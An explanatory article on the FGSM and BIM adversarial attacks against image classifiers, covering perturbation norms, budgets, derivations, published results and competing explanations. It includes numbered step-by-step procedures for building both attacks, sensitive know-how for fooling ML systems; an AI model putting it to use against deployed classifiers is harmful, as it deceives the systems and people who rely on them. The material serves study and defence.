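# FGSM and BIM attacks: how large their perturbations are and which defences work against them

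## Adversarial examples and how their size is measured

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. The best-studied cases are photographs. For example, a person looking at an altered picture still sees a panda, while an image classifier (a program that assigns each picture to one of a fixed set of classes) labels it a gibbon. The Fast Gradient Sign Method (FGSM) and the Basic Iterative Method (BIM) are two of the oldest methods for making such pictures. Both change the picture within a limit that the attacker fixes in advance. Other methods, including DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack, look for the smallest change that works. This difference matters when choosing a defence, because a common rule of thumb is to base that choice on the size of the change.

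Christian Szegedy, a researcher at Google, found such images in 2011 but set them aside for almost two years, according to an undated interview, Scale AI's *Christian Szegedy*. A colleague then proposed a joint paper on odd properties of neural networks. Some of the other contributors dropped out, and the paper that appeared in late 2013 was mostly about adversarial examples. Szegedy and colleagues took an image x and a wrong label, and searched for the nearest image x′ to which the network gave that label. According to *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), which introduced the Carlini-Wagner attack, this problem was too hard to solve directly. They therefore minimised a weighted sum of the squared distance between x and x′ and a loss that falls as the network gets closer to choosing the wrong label, and then searched for the weight that gave the closest image. On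 ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, people could not tell the altered images from the originals. The same altered image also often fooled networks with a different design or different training data.

Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, recalls coining the term "adversarial examples" while helping to write a 2013 paper, and credits Battista Biggio and colleagues with publishing similar attacks earlier that year. Goodfellow now prefers a broad definition that covers any input an attacker has designed to cause a mistake, even if it fails or did not start from a clean image. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, stays closer to the original usage, which requires the altered sample to resemble the original by some measure of distance. Research on FGSM and BIM nearly always uses this narrower definition. *Feature Squeezing* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017) states it as two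 conditions: the classifier labels the altered image x′ differently from the original x, and the distance between the two images is at most ε. An untargeted attacker accepts any wrong label, while a targeted attacker needs a particular one.

### Images, losses and gradients

A classifier takes an image as a list of n numbers. A handwritten digit from MNIST has 28 × 28 grey pixels, so n is 784. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 32 × 32 pixels, each with a red, green and blue value, so n is 3,072. Many ImageNet classifiers take colour images of 224 × 224 pixels, so n is 150,528. In an 8-bit file, each value is a whole number from 0 to 255.

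The classifier uses this list to compute one score, called a logit, for each class, and the class with the highest logit becomes the label. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. If the logits are 2 for cat, 1 for dog and −1 for truck, the probabilities are about 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the true class's probability, so it is 0.35 if the picture shows a cat. The loss is near zero for a confident correct answer and grows as the probability of the true class shrinks.

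Training lowers this loss by adjusting the network's weights, the millions of internal numbers that determine its output, while the images stay fixed. For each weight, the gradient gives the rate at which the loss changes when that weight changes slightly, and the training program moves every weight in the direction that reduces the loss.

An attacker holds the weights fixed and changes the image. The quantity needed is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input: n numbers, one for each pixel value, each giving the rate at which the loss rises as that value rises. Backpropagation, the same procedure that supplies the gradient for training, supplies this one cheaply too. Take an image of only four grey pixels with an input gradient of (0.02, −0.05, 0.01, 0.01) per level of brightness. If the attacker changes the pixels by (3, −4, 0, 12), the loss should rise by about

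0.02 × 3 + (−0.05) × (−4) + 0.01 × 0 + 0.01 × 12 = 0.38.

This is an estimate, accurate only while the gradient stays roughly constant over the distance moved. In the cat example, the loss would rise from 0.35 to 0.73 and the probability for cat would fall from 0.71 to 0.48. The label could well still be "cat", since the remaining 0.52 is split between dog and truck. An attacker can therefore raise the loss without changing the label.

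### Three ways to measure a change

The perturbation is the attacked image minus the original, in this case δ = (3, −4, 0, 12). Papers commonly use three measures of its size, called norms.

- L0 counts the values that changed at all. Here it is 3.
- L2 is the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of squares: √(9 + 16 + 0 + 144) = 13.
- L∞ is the largest change to any single value, which is 12. It also goes by the name of Chebyshev distance.

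A second perturbation of the same four pixels, (8, −8, 8, 8), shows why the choice of norm matters.

| Perturbation, in levels | L0 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, −4, 0, 12) | 3 | 13 | 12 |
| (8, −8, 8, 8) | 4 | 16 | 8 |

The second perturbation is larger than the first when measured by L2, but smaller when measured by L∞. A limit on L∞ lets the attacker change every value in the image, but only slightly. A limit on L2 allows large changes in a few places if the rest of the image stays nearly the same.

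Goodfellow gives an example from real digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1, in which L2 (Euclidean) distance rates harmless noise as a bigger change than the difference between two digits. Random noise of at most 0.3 per pixel, spread over all 784 pixels of a 4, has an L2 norm of 4.8 and leaves the 4 readable, while a 4 and a 9 in the same collection are only 2.83 apart. L∞ rates the noise as the smaller change, 0.3 against 1.0, because turning the 4 into the 9 changes some pixels from blank to full ink. Goodfellow argues for L∞ mainly for object recognition in images and does not claim that it tracks human vision.

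### Reading ε

The budget ε is the most by which any one pixel value may change, so it is a limit on the L∞ norm. Papers state it on one of two scales. On the 0 to 255 scale, ε = 8 means eight levels of brightness. Most software divides pixel values by 255, which turns the same budget into 8/255, or about 0.031. A budget of 0.3 on the 0 to 1 scale is about 77 levels. Rescaling also divides L2 norms by 255, but it doesn't change L0 because L0 is a count.

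Some networks rescale their inputs in other ways, and then multiplying ε by 255 doesn't give the perturbation's size in pixel levels. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), which introduced FGSM, uses ε = 0.007 for its panda picture. On a 0 to 1 scale that would be nearly two levels, but according to the paper it corresponds to one level, the smallest step in an 8-bit image, after GoogLeNet's input conversion. The paper also uses ε = 0.25 for MNIST, where pixel values run from 0 to 1, and ε = 0.1 for CIFAR-10 images whose standard deviation was about 0.5 after preprocessing. These three values are on different scales, so they can't be compared directly.

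The limit ε lets an experimenter reuse the original image's label without paying someone to look at the altered image, so ε should be as large as it can be while the true class stays the same. Goodfellow calls it a common misconception that the limit exists to keep the change invisible. Goodfellow and colleagues use this reasoning to defend an ε of 0.25 on MNIST, where each pixel roughly means "ink" or "no ink" and people can easily read the altered digits, although they can see the alteration.

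### Two problems an attacker can set

Attackers want the model to make a confident mistake, and they want the perturbation to be small. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024), a comparison of more than a hundred attack implementations, explains that making the mistake more confident also makes the perturbation bigger. Attackers therefore fix one quantity and optimise the other, which gives two families of attack.

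In a fixed-budget attack, the attacker chooses ε and looks for as much damage as possible within it:

maximise loss(x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε,

where y is the correct label and x + δ must remain a valid image. FGSM and BIM belong here, as does PGD (projected gradient descent), which in practice is BIM started from a random point inside the budget. Nothing in the problem rewards a smaller δ. A change of two levels might have been enough to fool the classifier, but an attacker who has set ε to 8 will usually end up using all eight.

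A minimum-norm attack has no budget. The attacker looks for the shortest perturbation that changes the label:

minimise ‖δ‖ subject to label(x + δ) ≠ y.

DeepFool, Carlini-Wagner and Szegedy's original search are attacks of this kind. Once the label has flipped, going further only makes the perturbation larger. The two families also tend to measure perturbation size differently. *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* (2017) lists FGSM and its iterative version as using the L∞ distance, and DeepFool and the most common form of Carlini-Wagner as using L2.

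This is why researchers often call FGSM and BIM perturbations "large" and those of DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner "small". *A Mask-Based Adversarial Defense Scheme* (2022), for instance, describes DeepFool as producing smaller perturbations than FGSM at similar rates of success. These labels are loose because they describe typical results of the two families, and an FGSM attacker can always choose a tiny ε.

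A perturbation can have a large L2 norm and still be invisible, as in the panda picture. Nearly all of the picture's 150,528 values change by one level, which gives an L2 norm of about √150,528, or 388 levels. Changing the red value of one black pixel from 0 to 255 gives a smaller L2 norm of 255 levels but leaves a visible red dot.

### Clean accuracy and robust accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share of images it still classifies correctly under attack, and this figure means little without the norm, perturbation budget and attack used to measure it.

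Researchers who run fixed-budget attacks report a success rate at one ε, whereas those who run minimum-norm attacks often report the median length of the perturbations they found. Cinà and colleagues point out that these figures are not directly comparable. Plotting robust accuracy against ε allows the two kinds of attack to be compared. Suppose a tester runs a minimum-norm attack on ten images and records the smallest L∞ change that fooled the model on each, in levels: 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 3, 5, 6, 9 and 12. The model misclassified the image recorded as 0 before any change was made, so clean accuracy is 90%. Six images needed more than 2 levels, so robust accuracy is 60% at ε = 2. It falls to 40% at ε = 4 and 20% at ε = 8.

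All of these are upper bounds on the smallest perturbation needed. If one attack succeeds with a change of 9 levels, a better attack might succeed with 4. High robust accuracy may therefore result from either a strong defence or a weak attack.

Testing at a single ε can mislead even when the attack is good, because one model may be more robust at a small ε and another at a larger one. RobustBench, a public ranking of defended models, tests each model at a fixed ε with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) checked how much the ranking depends on that ε. When they moved ε away from the official value, nearly every defence changed rank. On CIFAR-10, under L2, 17 defences moved by five places or more.

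Raising robust accuracy often lowers clean accuracy, and how much clean accuracy to give up depends on how often attacks occur. If a share q of the inputs is adversarial, overall accuracy is (1 − q) × clean accuracy + q × robust accuracy. Goodfellow applied this reasoning to an ImageNet model retrained with a method named ALP, and found that it had higher overall accuracy than the undefended model only if more than about 7.1% of the inputs were adversarial. A stronger attack than the one tested would raise that threshold.

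### What the attacker knows

A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including its weights and any defence. In studies of defences, a grey-box attacker knows the classifier but is unaware of the defence in front of it, and a black-box attacker knows neither. Goodfellow warns that authors use "black box" inconsistently. Some let the attacker send trial images and see the answers, and others do not, so readers need to check what access each study allowed.

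Keeping a model's details secret protects it less than one might expect. A black-box attacker can train a substitute classifier, use its input gradients to make adversarial images, and hope that they also fool the target. In an experiment that Goodfellow reproduces, Liu and colleagues built images to fool four networks at once and tested them on a fifth that was not used to make them. The fifth network classified between 0% and 6% of the images correctly, depending on which network it was. The perturbations were fairly large, with a root-mean-square size (the L2 norm divided by √n) of about 17 levels per pixel value.

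It also matters whether the attacker knows about the defence. Xu and colleagues tested their defence, which reduces the number of colours and smooths the image, against eleven attacks made without knowledge of it. They left adaptive attacks, which are designed with the defence in mind, to future work. Much of the evidence on defences comes from grey-box tests, in which the attacker doesn't know about the defence.

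### Two defences and a rule for choosing between them

Input transformation alters every image before classification, for example by compressing or resizing it, to try to disrupt the perturbation. Adversarial training retrains the classifier on attacked images with their correct labels.

The rule of thumb is to retrain the classifier against attacks with large perturbations, such as FGSM and BIM, and to transform the input against attacks with small ones, such as DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner. This has some intuitive appeal, because a little compression seems likely to remove a faint, finely tuned change, while a larger one might survive, so the classifier has to learn to ignore it. *Attack Agnostic Adversarial Defense via Visual Imperceptible Bound* (2020) comes close to stating half of the rule when it ranks retraining as the most robust defence known and adds that retrained models remain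 vulnerable to optimisation-based attacks, which include Carlini-Wagner.

Goodfellow divides the problem differently, by who moves first. If the attacker does, the defender's task is easy, and either of the same two defences may work, training on the attacks or designing preprocessing that removes them. If the defender moves first and the attacker can respond, the task becomes extremely difficult. The rule of thumb accounts for the perturbation's size but not for who moves first.

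## How to build an FGSM attack

An FGSM attacker tries to raise the loss as much as possible with a perturbation no larger than ε. The loss of a large network is too complicated a function of the image to maximize exactly, so FGSM replaces it with a linear approximation, which can be maximized exactly with a few lines of algebra.

### Deriving the formula

Write J(x, y) for the loss and g for its gradient with respect to the image, with one entry for each pixel value. For a small enough change δ,

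J(x + δ, y) ≈ J(x, y) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ.

The attacker can't alter J(x, y), so the task is to make the sum large. Each δᵢ appears in only one term, and a limit on the L∞ norm restricts each δᵢ separately, so the attacker can settle the pixels one at a time. If gᵢ is positive, the best choice is +ε, and if gᵢ is negative, it is −ε. Either way the term equals ε|gᵢ|. The whole perturbation is ε·sign(g), and the attacked image is

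x′ = x + ε·sign(∇J(x, y)).

The approximation predicts that the loss will rise by ε(|g₁| + … + |gₙ|).

The four-pixel image from the previous section had the gradient (0.02, −0.05, 0.01, 0.01) per level of brightness. With ε = 8, FGSM produces the perturbation (8, −8, 8, 8), with a predicted rise in the loss of 8 × 0.09 = 0.72. The perturbation (3, −4, 0, 12) raised the loss by only 0.38, even though it changed one pixel by 12 levels.

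The derivation also shows why every pixel moves by the full ε. The sign function discards the size of each gradient entry, so the third pixel moves as far as the second, although changing it affects the loss only a fifth as much. Moving the third pixel less would reduce the predicted rise in loss, and the attacker couldn't compensate by moving another pixel further than ε. An L2 limit allows that trade. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, point out that the best perturbation under an L2 limit is parallel to the gradient, so pixels with small gradients hardly move.

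### The procedure

1. Choose ε and express it in the units of the network's input. If the software rescales images before classifying them, it is easiest to treat the rescaling as the network's first layer, so that ε and the gradient both refer to ordinary pixel values.
2. Pass the image through the network and compute the cross-entropy loss for the correct label.
3. Backpropagate to the image, leaving the weights alone. This gives n numbers.
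4. Take the sign of each number, multiply by ε and add the result to the image.
5. Clip every value to the valid range, 0 to 255.
6. Classify the result. The attack has succeeded if the network labelled the original correctly and labels the new image incorrectly.

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) note in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* that the attack needs only one call to backpropagation. Their clipping formula keeps each pixel value between 0 and 255 and within ε of the original. A single FGSM step can't leave the ε range, so only the limits at 0 and 255 matter. With ε = 8, a pixel at 250 with a positive gradient would go to 258, so clipping sets it to 255. Clipping matters more on MNIST, where nearly every pixel is close to one of the limits, 0 or 1. A pixel at 0 can only increase, so clipping leaves it unchanged when its gradient is negative.

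Saving the attacked image as an 8-bit file can push the perturbation over its budget. On the 0 to 1 scale, ε = 0.03 is 7.65 pixel levels, and rounding turns most of those changes into 8. A budget that is a whole number of levels avoids this.

Anyone who uses a software library should check what its FGSM function does. Papernot, Faghri and colleagues (2016), in *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library*, describe clipping as an option, so a tester has to switch it on. They also print the FGSM update as x + ε·∇J, without taking the gradient's sign. On the four-pixel image with ε = 8, that formula would change each pixel by at most 0.4 of a level, and rounding would then remove the perturbation.

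### Why many small changes add up

FGSM is easiest to understand on a linear classifier. Suppose the classifier tells cats from dogs in CIFAR-10 photographs by computing a score w·x, where x contains the photograph's 3,072 pixel values, each between 0 and 1, and w contains one weight for each value. A positive score means cat. Some of the weights are 0.01 and the rest are −0.01.

With ε = 8/255, the attacker lowers every pixel that has a positive weight and raises every pixel that has a negative one. Each change takes 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.0003, off the score. All 3,072 changes push the same way, so the score falls by

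3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.96.

Suppose instead that a coin toss decides whether each pixel goes up or down by the same eight levels. Most of the changes cancel, so the standard deviation of the total is only √3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.017. This is smaller than the FGSM shift by a factor of √n, which is about 55 here. If the score for a cat picture was 1, FGSM reduces it almost to zero, and a perturbation of nine levels would flip the label. Random noise of the same size barely changes the score.

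Goodfellow and colleagues showed that, in general, if there are n pixels and the average size of a weight is m, the score shifts by εmn. The shift grows with n, while the L∞ norm of the perturbation stays at ε. They concluded that a linear model will have adversarial examples if its input has enough dimensions, and that deep networks are vulnerable because they are too linear, whereas earlier explanations had blamed extreme nonlinearity. In support, they noted that designers build networks from nearly linear parts because such networks are easier to train. The most common part, the ReLU, outputs zero for a negative input and passes a positive one on unchanged.

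### What the 2014 experiments found

Goodfellow and colleagues began with logistic regression, a linear classifier that outputs a probability, and trained it to separate handwritten 3s from 7s. The loss depends on the image only through w·x, so FGSM finds the exact worst perturbation within the budget. The gradient has the same signs for every 3 and the opposite signs for every 7, so the attacker adds one fixed pattern to all the 3s and subtracts it from all the 7s. At ε = 0.25, the attack raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

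They then attacked classifiers for all ten digits and for CIFAR-10.

| Images | Classifier | ε | Error under FGSM | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Softmax (linear) | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| MNIST | Maxout network | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| MNIST | Twelve maxout networks, averaged | 0.25 | 91.1% | not given |
| MNIST | RBF network | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |
| CIFAR-10, preprocessed | Convolutional maxout network | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

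A maxout unit outputs the largest of several linear functions of its input, so a maxout network is built from linear pieces. Averaging twelve maxout networks gave little protection, which is evidence against the idea that adversarial examples come from the quirks of individual networks. An RBF (radial basis function) network is much less linear, because its response to a class weakens as the image moves away from a stored pattern. It still made many mistakes on adversarial images, but its average confidence in those mistakes was 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on clean images.

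The linear explanation also accounts for why one adversarial image often fools several models. If different networks all roughly resemble the linear classifier for the same data, they should make the same mistakes. Goodfellow and colleagues made adversarial images with a maxout network and tested them on a softmax classifier and an RBF network. When the softmax classifier and the maxout network were both wrong, they chose the same digit 84.6% of the time. For the RBF and maxout networks, the figure was 54.3%. The researchers acknowledged that their hypothesis did not explain all of the shared mistakes.

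These results are now mainly of historical interest. The networks were small, and the MNIST budget of 0.25 is about 64 grey levels out of 255. The best-known result, the panda at ε = 0.007, is a single image, and the paper gives no error rate for ImageNet.

### Choices the attacker makes

After choosing ε, the attacker must decide which label to use in the loss. The standard formula uses the true label. An attacker who doesn't know it can use the label that the network predicts, which is the same if the image is correctly classified. If the network already gets the image wrong, a step away from the predicted label might accidentally lead back to the right one. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) nevertheless recommends the predicted label for evaluations, because a network trained on FGSM images can learn to identify the true label from the perturbation.

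For a targeted attack, the attacker picks a wrong label t and moves the image towards it:

x′ = x − ε·sign(∇J(x, t)).

The sign is now negative because the attacker wants to reduce the loss for t. Choosing a target matters most when a dataset has many similar classes. Kurakin and colleagues observe that an untargeted attack on ImageNet may only change the predicted label from one breed of sled dog to another. They therefore targeted the class to which the network gave the lowest probability, which tends to produce more serious errors, such as mistaking a dog for an aeroplane. A single targeted step often fails to make the network predict t, even if it changes the prediction to some third class, which would be enough for an untargeted attack.

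### When one long step misses

FGSM measures the slope of the loss at the original image and then assumes that this slope holds all the way to the edge of the budget. Suppose that, s levels along the FGSM direction, the loss is really

0.35 + 0.1s − 0.0125s².

The loss starts at 0.35 with a slope of 0.1 per level, so for ε = 8 the attacker expects it to rise by 0.8. The true loss peaks at 0.55 after four levels and falls back to 0.35 after eight. The full step therefore leaves the loss unchanged, while half the step would have raised it by 0.2.

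The loss of a real network curves enough that a single gradient step can fall well short of an iterative attack. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) compared the two on Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier with ordinary training. On average, the single step reached only about 19% of the iterative attack's loss. The average cosine similarity between the two perturbations was 0.13, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. If both attacks had moved every pixel by the full ε, a similarity of 0.13 would mean they moved only about 57% of the pixels in the same direction.

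Tramèr and colleagues also improved the attack with little extra computation. Their version uses half the budget for a random step, computes the gradient at the new point, and uses the other half for a step in the direction of that gradient's sign. At a budget of 16 levels, this raised the error rate of the same Inception v3 model from 69.6% to 80.0%. Random noise does almost nothing by itself, as the linear example showed, so the gain must come from a more useful gradient. They infer that the loss is less smooth close to the original image than a short distance away.

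The gradient at the original image also becomes less useful for finding adversarial perturbations as the perturbation budget grows. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) ran PGD from many random starting points on MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. Larger perturbations correlated less with the gradient at the original image. Some successful perturbations pointed against that gradient, in directions where the linear approximation used by FGSM would predict a lower loss.

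Papernot and colleagues write that a larger ε makes misclassification more likely. This is true for a linear classifier but can be false when the loss is curved. On ImageNet, Kurakin and colleagues report an FGSM error rate of about 63% to 69% for ε from 2 to 32 levels, so making ε sixteen times as large made little difference to the error rate. A tester can guard against overshooting by computing the gradient once, trying several step lengths up to ε, and counting the attack as successful if any of them works. Each extra length requires one more classification but no further gradient computation.

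### How much of the linear explanation survives

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, object to the argument from dimension. The shift εmn grows with the number of pixels, but so does the score w·x that the attacker has to overcome, so their ratio stays the same. They tested this by enlarging the 3s and 7s from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels and training a linear classifier at each size. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7%. To fool either one on 99% of the test digits, the attacker needed a root-mean-square change of about 0.16 per pixel, although the larger images had more than fifty times as many pixels.

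They also built a linear problem with no adversarial examples. Each image had 100 × 100 pixels, with random noise in the left half and either solid black or solid white in the right half. The trained classifier ignored the noise and weighted the right half evenly. An attacker has to turn the right half grey to reach the boundary between the classes, and a person would then be unsure of the class as well. Linearity and high dimension are therefore not sufficient for adversarial examples, because the classifier must also give weight to features that people don't use.

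Simon-Gabriel and colleagues agree that the shift εmn grows with the number of inputs, n, but in proportion to √n rather than n, because standard practice sets a network's initial weights in proportion to 1/√n. An ImageNet picture of 224 × 224 pixels has 49 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 picture, which would make the shift 7 times as large. They proved the √n growth for a wide class of untrained networks. They then trained networks on CIFAR-10 images enlarged to as much as 256 × 256 pixels by copying pixels, and found that the size of the gradient still grew with √n. The attacks used an ε of only 0.08% of the pixel range, about a fifth of one level, which an 8-bit file can't store. Strong regularisation that penalises large gradients removed the growth.

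That last finding may reconcile the two experiments. If every pixel appears k times and each weight is k times smaller, the classifier's score and vulnerability don't change. Training the linear classifiers that Tanay and Griffin used favours small weights and so tends to produce this solution, whereas ordinary training of deep networks apparently doesn't.

*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) challenges the linear explanation more directly. A ReLU network divides the space of images into regions, and within each region its output is an exactly linear function of the image. Sotoudeh and Thakur developed a way to find every point where a straight line passes from one region into another, and applied it to the line from an image to its FGSM version. The line crossed many regions, whereas on the strictest reading of the linear explanation both ends should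 lie in the same one. It also usually crossed more regions than a line of the same length in a random direction. For normally trained networks on one of their two datasets, the median ratio of regions crossed by the FGSM line to those crossed by the random line was 1.36. The lower quartile was 0.99, so about a quarter of the FGSM lines crossed no more regions than the random ones.

Sotoudeh and Thakur acknowledge that crossing many regions would not matter if the gradient were nearly the same in all of them. They therefore compared the gradient at the original image with the gradients along the line, and found an average error of more than 250%. They also found that networks trained to resist attacks crossed up to five times fewer regions than ordinary ones. This counts against the view that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear, since the more robust networks were also more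 linear.

The linear explanation has been proved for networks with random weights. *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2021) proved that one step along the gradient is enough to change the sign of the output. This step is parallel to the gradient, without FGSM's sign function, and its length is roughly the image's length divided by √n. *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) extended the result to any fixed number of layers. Despite the kinks, the gradient of such a network hardly changes over the distance the attacker needs to cover. These results leave open whether trained networks stay this close to linear, and the 250% error suggests that those Sotoudeh and Thakur examined do not.

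Researchers have not yet agreed on why trained networks are sensitive to these particular directions. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, propose that a main cause is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. The features then have to share directions. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) explains that activating one feature therefore partly activates others. Gorton and Lewis report that changing the amount of superposition in small artificial models changed their robustness. In ResNet18, a standard image classifier, they tested only the reverse and found that training for robustness changed the superposition.

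FGSM works because small changes that follow the signs of the gradient add up, while random ones cancel. The size of a network's gradients is therefore a good measure of its vulnerability when the perturbation budget is small. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks by several methods and attacked them with PGD at 0.5% of the pixel range, or about 1.3 levels. The average size of a network's gradients predicted its vulnerability almost perfectly, whichever training method was used. This linear approximation is much less reliable at budgets of 8 or 16 levels, where an attacker does better to recompute the gradient during the attack.

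## How to build a BIM attack

The Basic Iterative Method (BIM) replaces FGSM's single long step with many short ones and computes a new gradient before each. FGSM with ε = 8 did not increase the curved loss in the previous section. An attacker who takes one-level steps increases it for four steps, then stays at the peak, where the slope is zero. The loss ends at 0.55 instead of 0.35.

### The algorithm

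Kurakin and colleagues introduced BIM in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*. Starting from the original image, x₀ = x, they repeat the update

xₖ₊₁ = Clip(xₖ + α·sign(∇J(xₖ, y))),

where α is the step size, the distance that each pixel value moves in one step. Line by line, the attacker does the following:

1. Choose ε, α and the number of steps, and make a copy of the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the copy, as in FGSM.
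3. Move every pixel value by α in the direction of its gradient's sign.
4. Clip every value so that it lies within ε of the original and between 0 and 255.
5. Return to line 2 with the altered copy. When the steps run out, classify the result.

The ε-box is the set of images within ε of the original at every pixel. BIM clips to this box at every step, so with ε = 8, a pixel that starts at 250 can end anywhere from 242 to 255, however many steps the attack takes. Clipping around the previous copy instead of the original is a mistake, because it lets the perturbation grow with each step and exceed ε.

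Kurakin and colleagues set α to one intensity level, so pixel values stay whole numbers and saving the image as an 8-bit file doesn't change them. They set the number of steps to the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε.

| ε | ε + 4 | 1.25ε | Steps taken | Steps to spare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| 8 | 12 | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| 16 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 4 |
| 32 | 36 | 40 | 36 | 4 |

The rule for the number of steps is a heuristic. It gives a pixel enough steps to reach the edge of the box, but few enough to keep the experiments practical to run. Each step needs its own backpropagation pass, so an attack at ε = 8 takes about ten times as much computation as FGSM.

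### Why BIM need not fill the box

Two pixels at ε = 8 show how BIM and FGSM differ. Over BIM's ten steps, the gradient at pixel A never changes sign, while the gradient at pixel B is positive in seven steps and negative in three.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign for A | + | + | + | + | + | + | + | + | + | + |
| Total change to A | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
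| Sign for B | + | + | + | − | + | + | − | + | + | − |
| Total change to B | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

Clipping stops pixel A at +8, while pixel B ends at +4. FGSM would have moved both by +8 because it uses only the signs in the first column. A pixel's gradient can change sign between steps because it depends on all the other pixels, which are also changing.

A pixel that takes seven steps up and three down ends at +4 in any order, because seven upward steps can't reach the limit of 8. The order matters when the steps could carry a pixel past the limit. With nine steps up and one down, the pixel ends at +8 if the downward step comes first, but at +7 if it comes last, because clipping has already removed the ninth upward step.

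If half the pixels behaved like A and half like B, the root-mean-square change would be 6.3 levels, compared with 8 for FGSM, but the L∞ norm would still be 8. Kurakin and colleagues observed the same effect in real images at ε = 32, where the iterative perturbations looked finer than those of FGSM and did not always lie on the border of the box.

### What the 2016 comparison found

Kurakin and colleagues attacked Inception v3 with all 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set, at budgets (ε) from 2 to 128 levels. Even at the smallest budget, FGSM halved top-1 accuracy, the share of images whose highest-scoring class is correct. Accuracy then stayed roughly level up to ε = 32 and fell almost to zero by ε = 128, where the perturbation is so large that people can't recognise the picture either. BIM lowered accuracy more than FGSM did below ε = 48, but it didn't improve at larger budgets.

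A third attack in the comparison repeats the targeted step from the previous section, again aiming for the class with the lowest predicted probability. It uses the same step size and number of steps as BIM. It made the network misclassify most images, even with a small limit on perturbation size.

In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin and colleagues give figures for Inception v3 networks with ordinary training. The FGSM row comes from a network earlier in training, which is why its clean accuracy is lower.

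| Attack, top-1 accuracy | Clean | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 76.8% | 40.7% | 39.0% | 37.9% | 36.7% |
| One step towards the least likely class | 78.4% | 30.8% | 27.2% | 27.2% | 29.5% |
| BIM | 78.3% | 31.4% | 28.1% | 26.4% | 25.9% |
| BIM towards the least likely class | 78.3% | 23.3% | 5.5% | 1.8% | 0.7% |

By this measure BIM is hardly better than a single step towards the least likely class. But BIM lowers top-5 accuracy much more, which counts an image as correct if the true class is among the five highest scores. At ε = 8, top-5 accuracy was 55.1% with the single step and 30.2% with BIM. BIM usually pushes the true class well down the list, while the single step often leaves it near the top.

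The last row also shows that the attack, not the network, caused the floor of about 26% under BIM. Both iterative attacks had the same budget and took the same steps, so for nearly every image that survived BIM, the box contained an image that would have fooled the network, but BIM failed to find it. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017) reports no such floor. At ε = 16, plain BIM fooled each of four undefended networks, including Inception v3, nearly 100% of the time. The 2016 figures therefore understate how strong BIM can be.

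BIM's images are less useful than FGSM's against a network that the attacker can't inspect. Kurakin and colleagues took images that fooled one Inception v3 network at ε = 16 and showed them to a second, trained separately. The second network misclassified 56% of the FGSM images, 46% of the BIM images and 13% of those aimed at the least likely class. They suggest that iterative attacks may overfit to the details of one network. Printing and photographing the images also undid BIM's perturbations more often than FGSM's.

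*Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* addresses this weakness by keeping a running total of past gradients and following the sign of that total at each step. This more than doubled BIM's success rate in most tests on networks the attacker had no access to. A running total should change sign less often than a single gradient, so pixels should reverse direction less often and end nearer the edge of the box.

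### Versions that share the name

Papers and software use the name BIM for attacks that start and stop differently, and the choice affects the size of the perturbation.

Kurakin and colleagues run every step, even after the label has changed. Strauss, Hanselmann and colleagues do the same in *Ensemble Methods as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks* (2018), but they use only just enough steps to reach ε. On MNIST, they take eight steps of 0.025 at ε = 0.2. A pixel can therefore reach the ε limit only if its gradient never changes sign, and a single reversed step leaves its total change at 0.15.

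*Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn* (Katzir and Elovici, 2019) describes a version of BIM that stops as soon as the network misclassifies the image. If the label changes after three one-level steps, no pixel has moved more than three levels, although ε is 8. Running all ten steps on the same image could move many pixels by eight levels. Stopping early therefore gives a smaller perturbation and often leaves the image only just across the boundary between classes. This makes BIM behave rather like a minimum-norm attack, although it does not search for a shorter route to the boundary.

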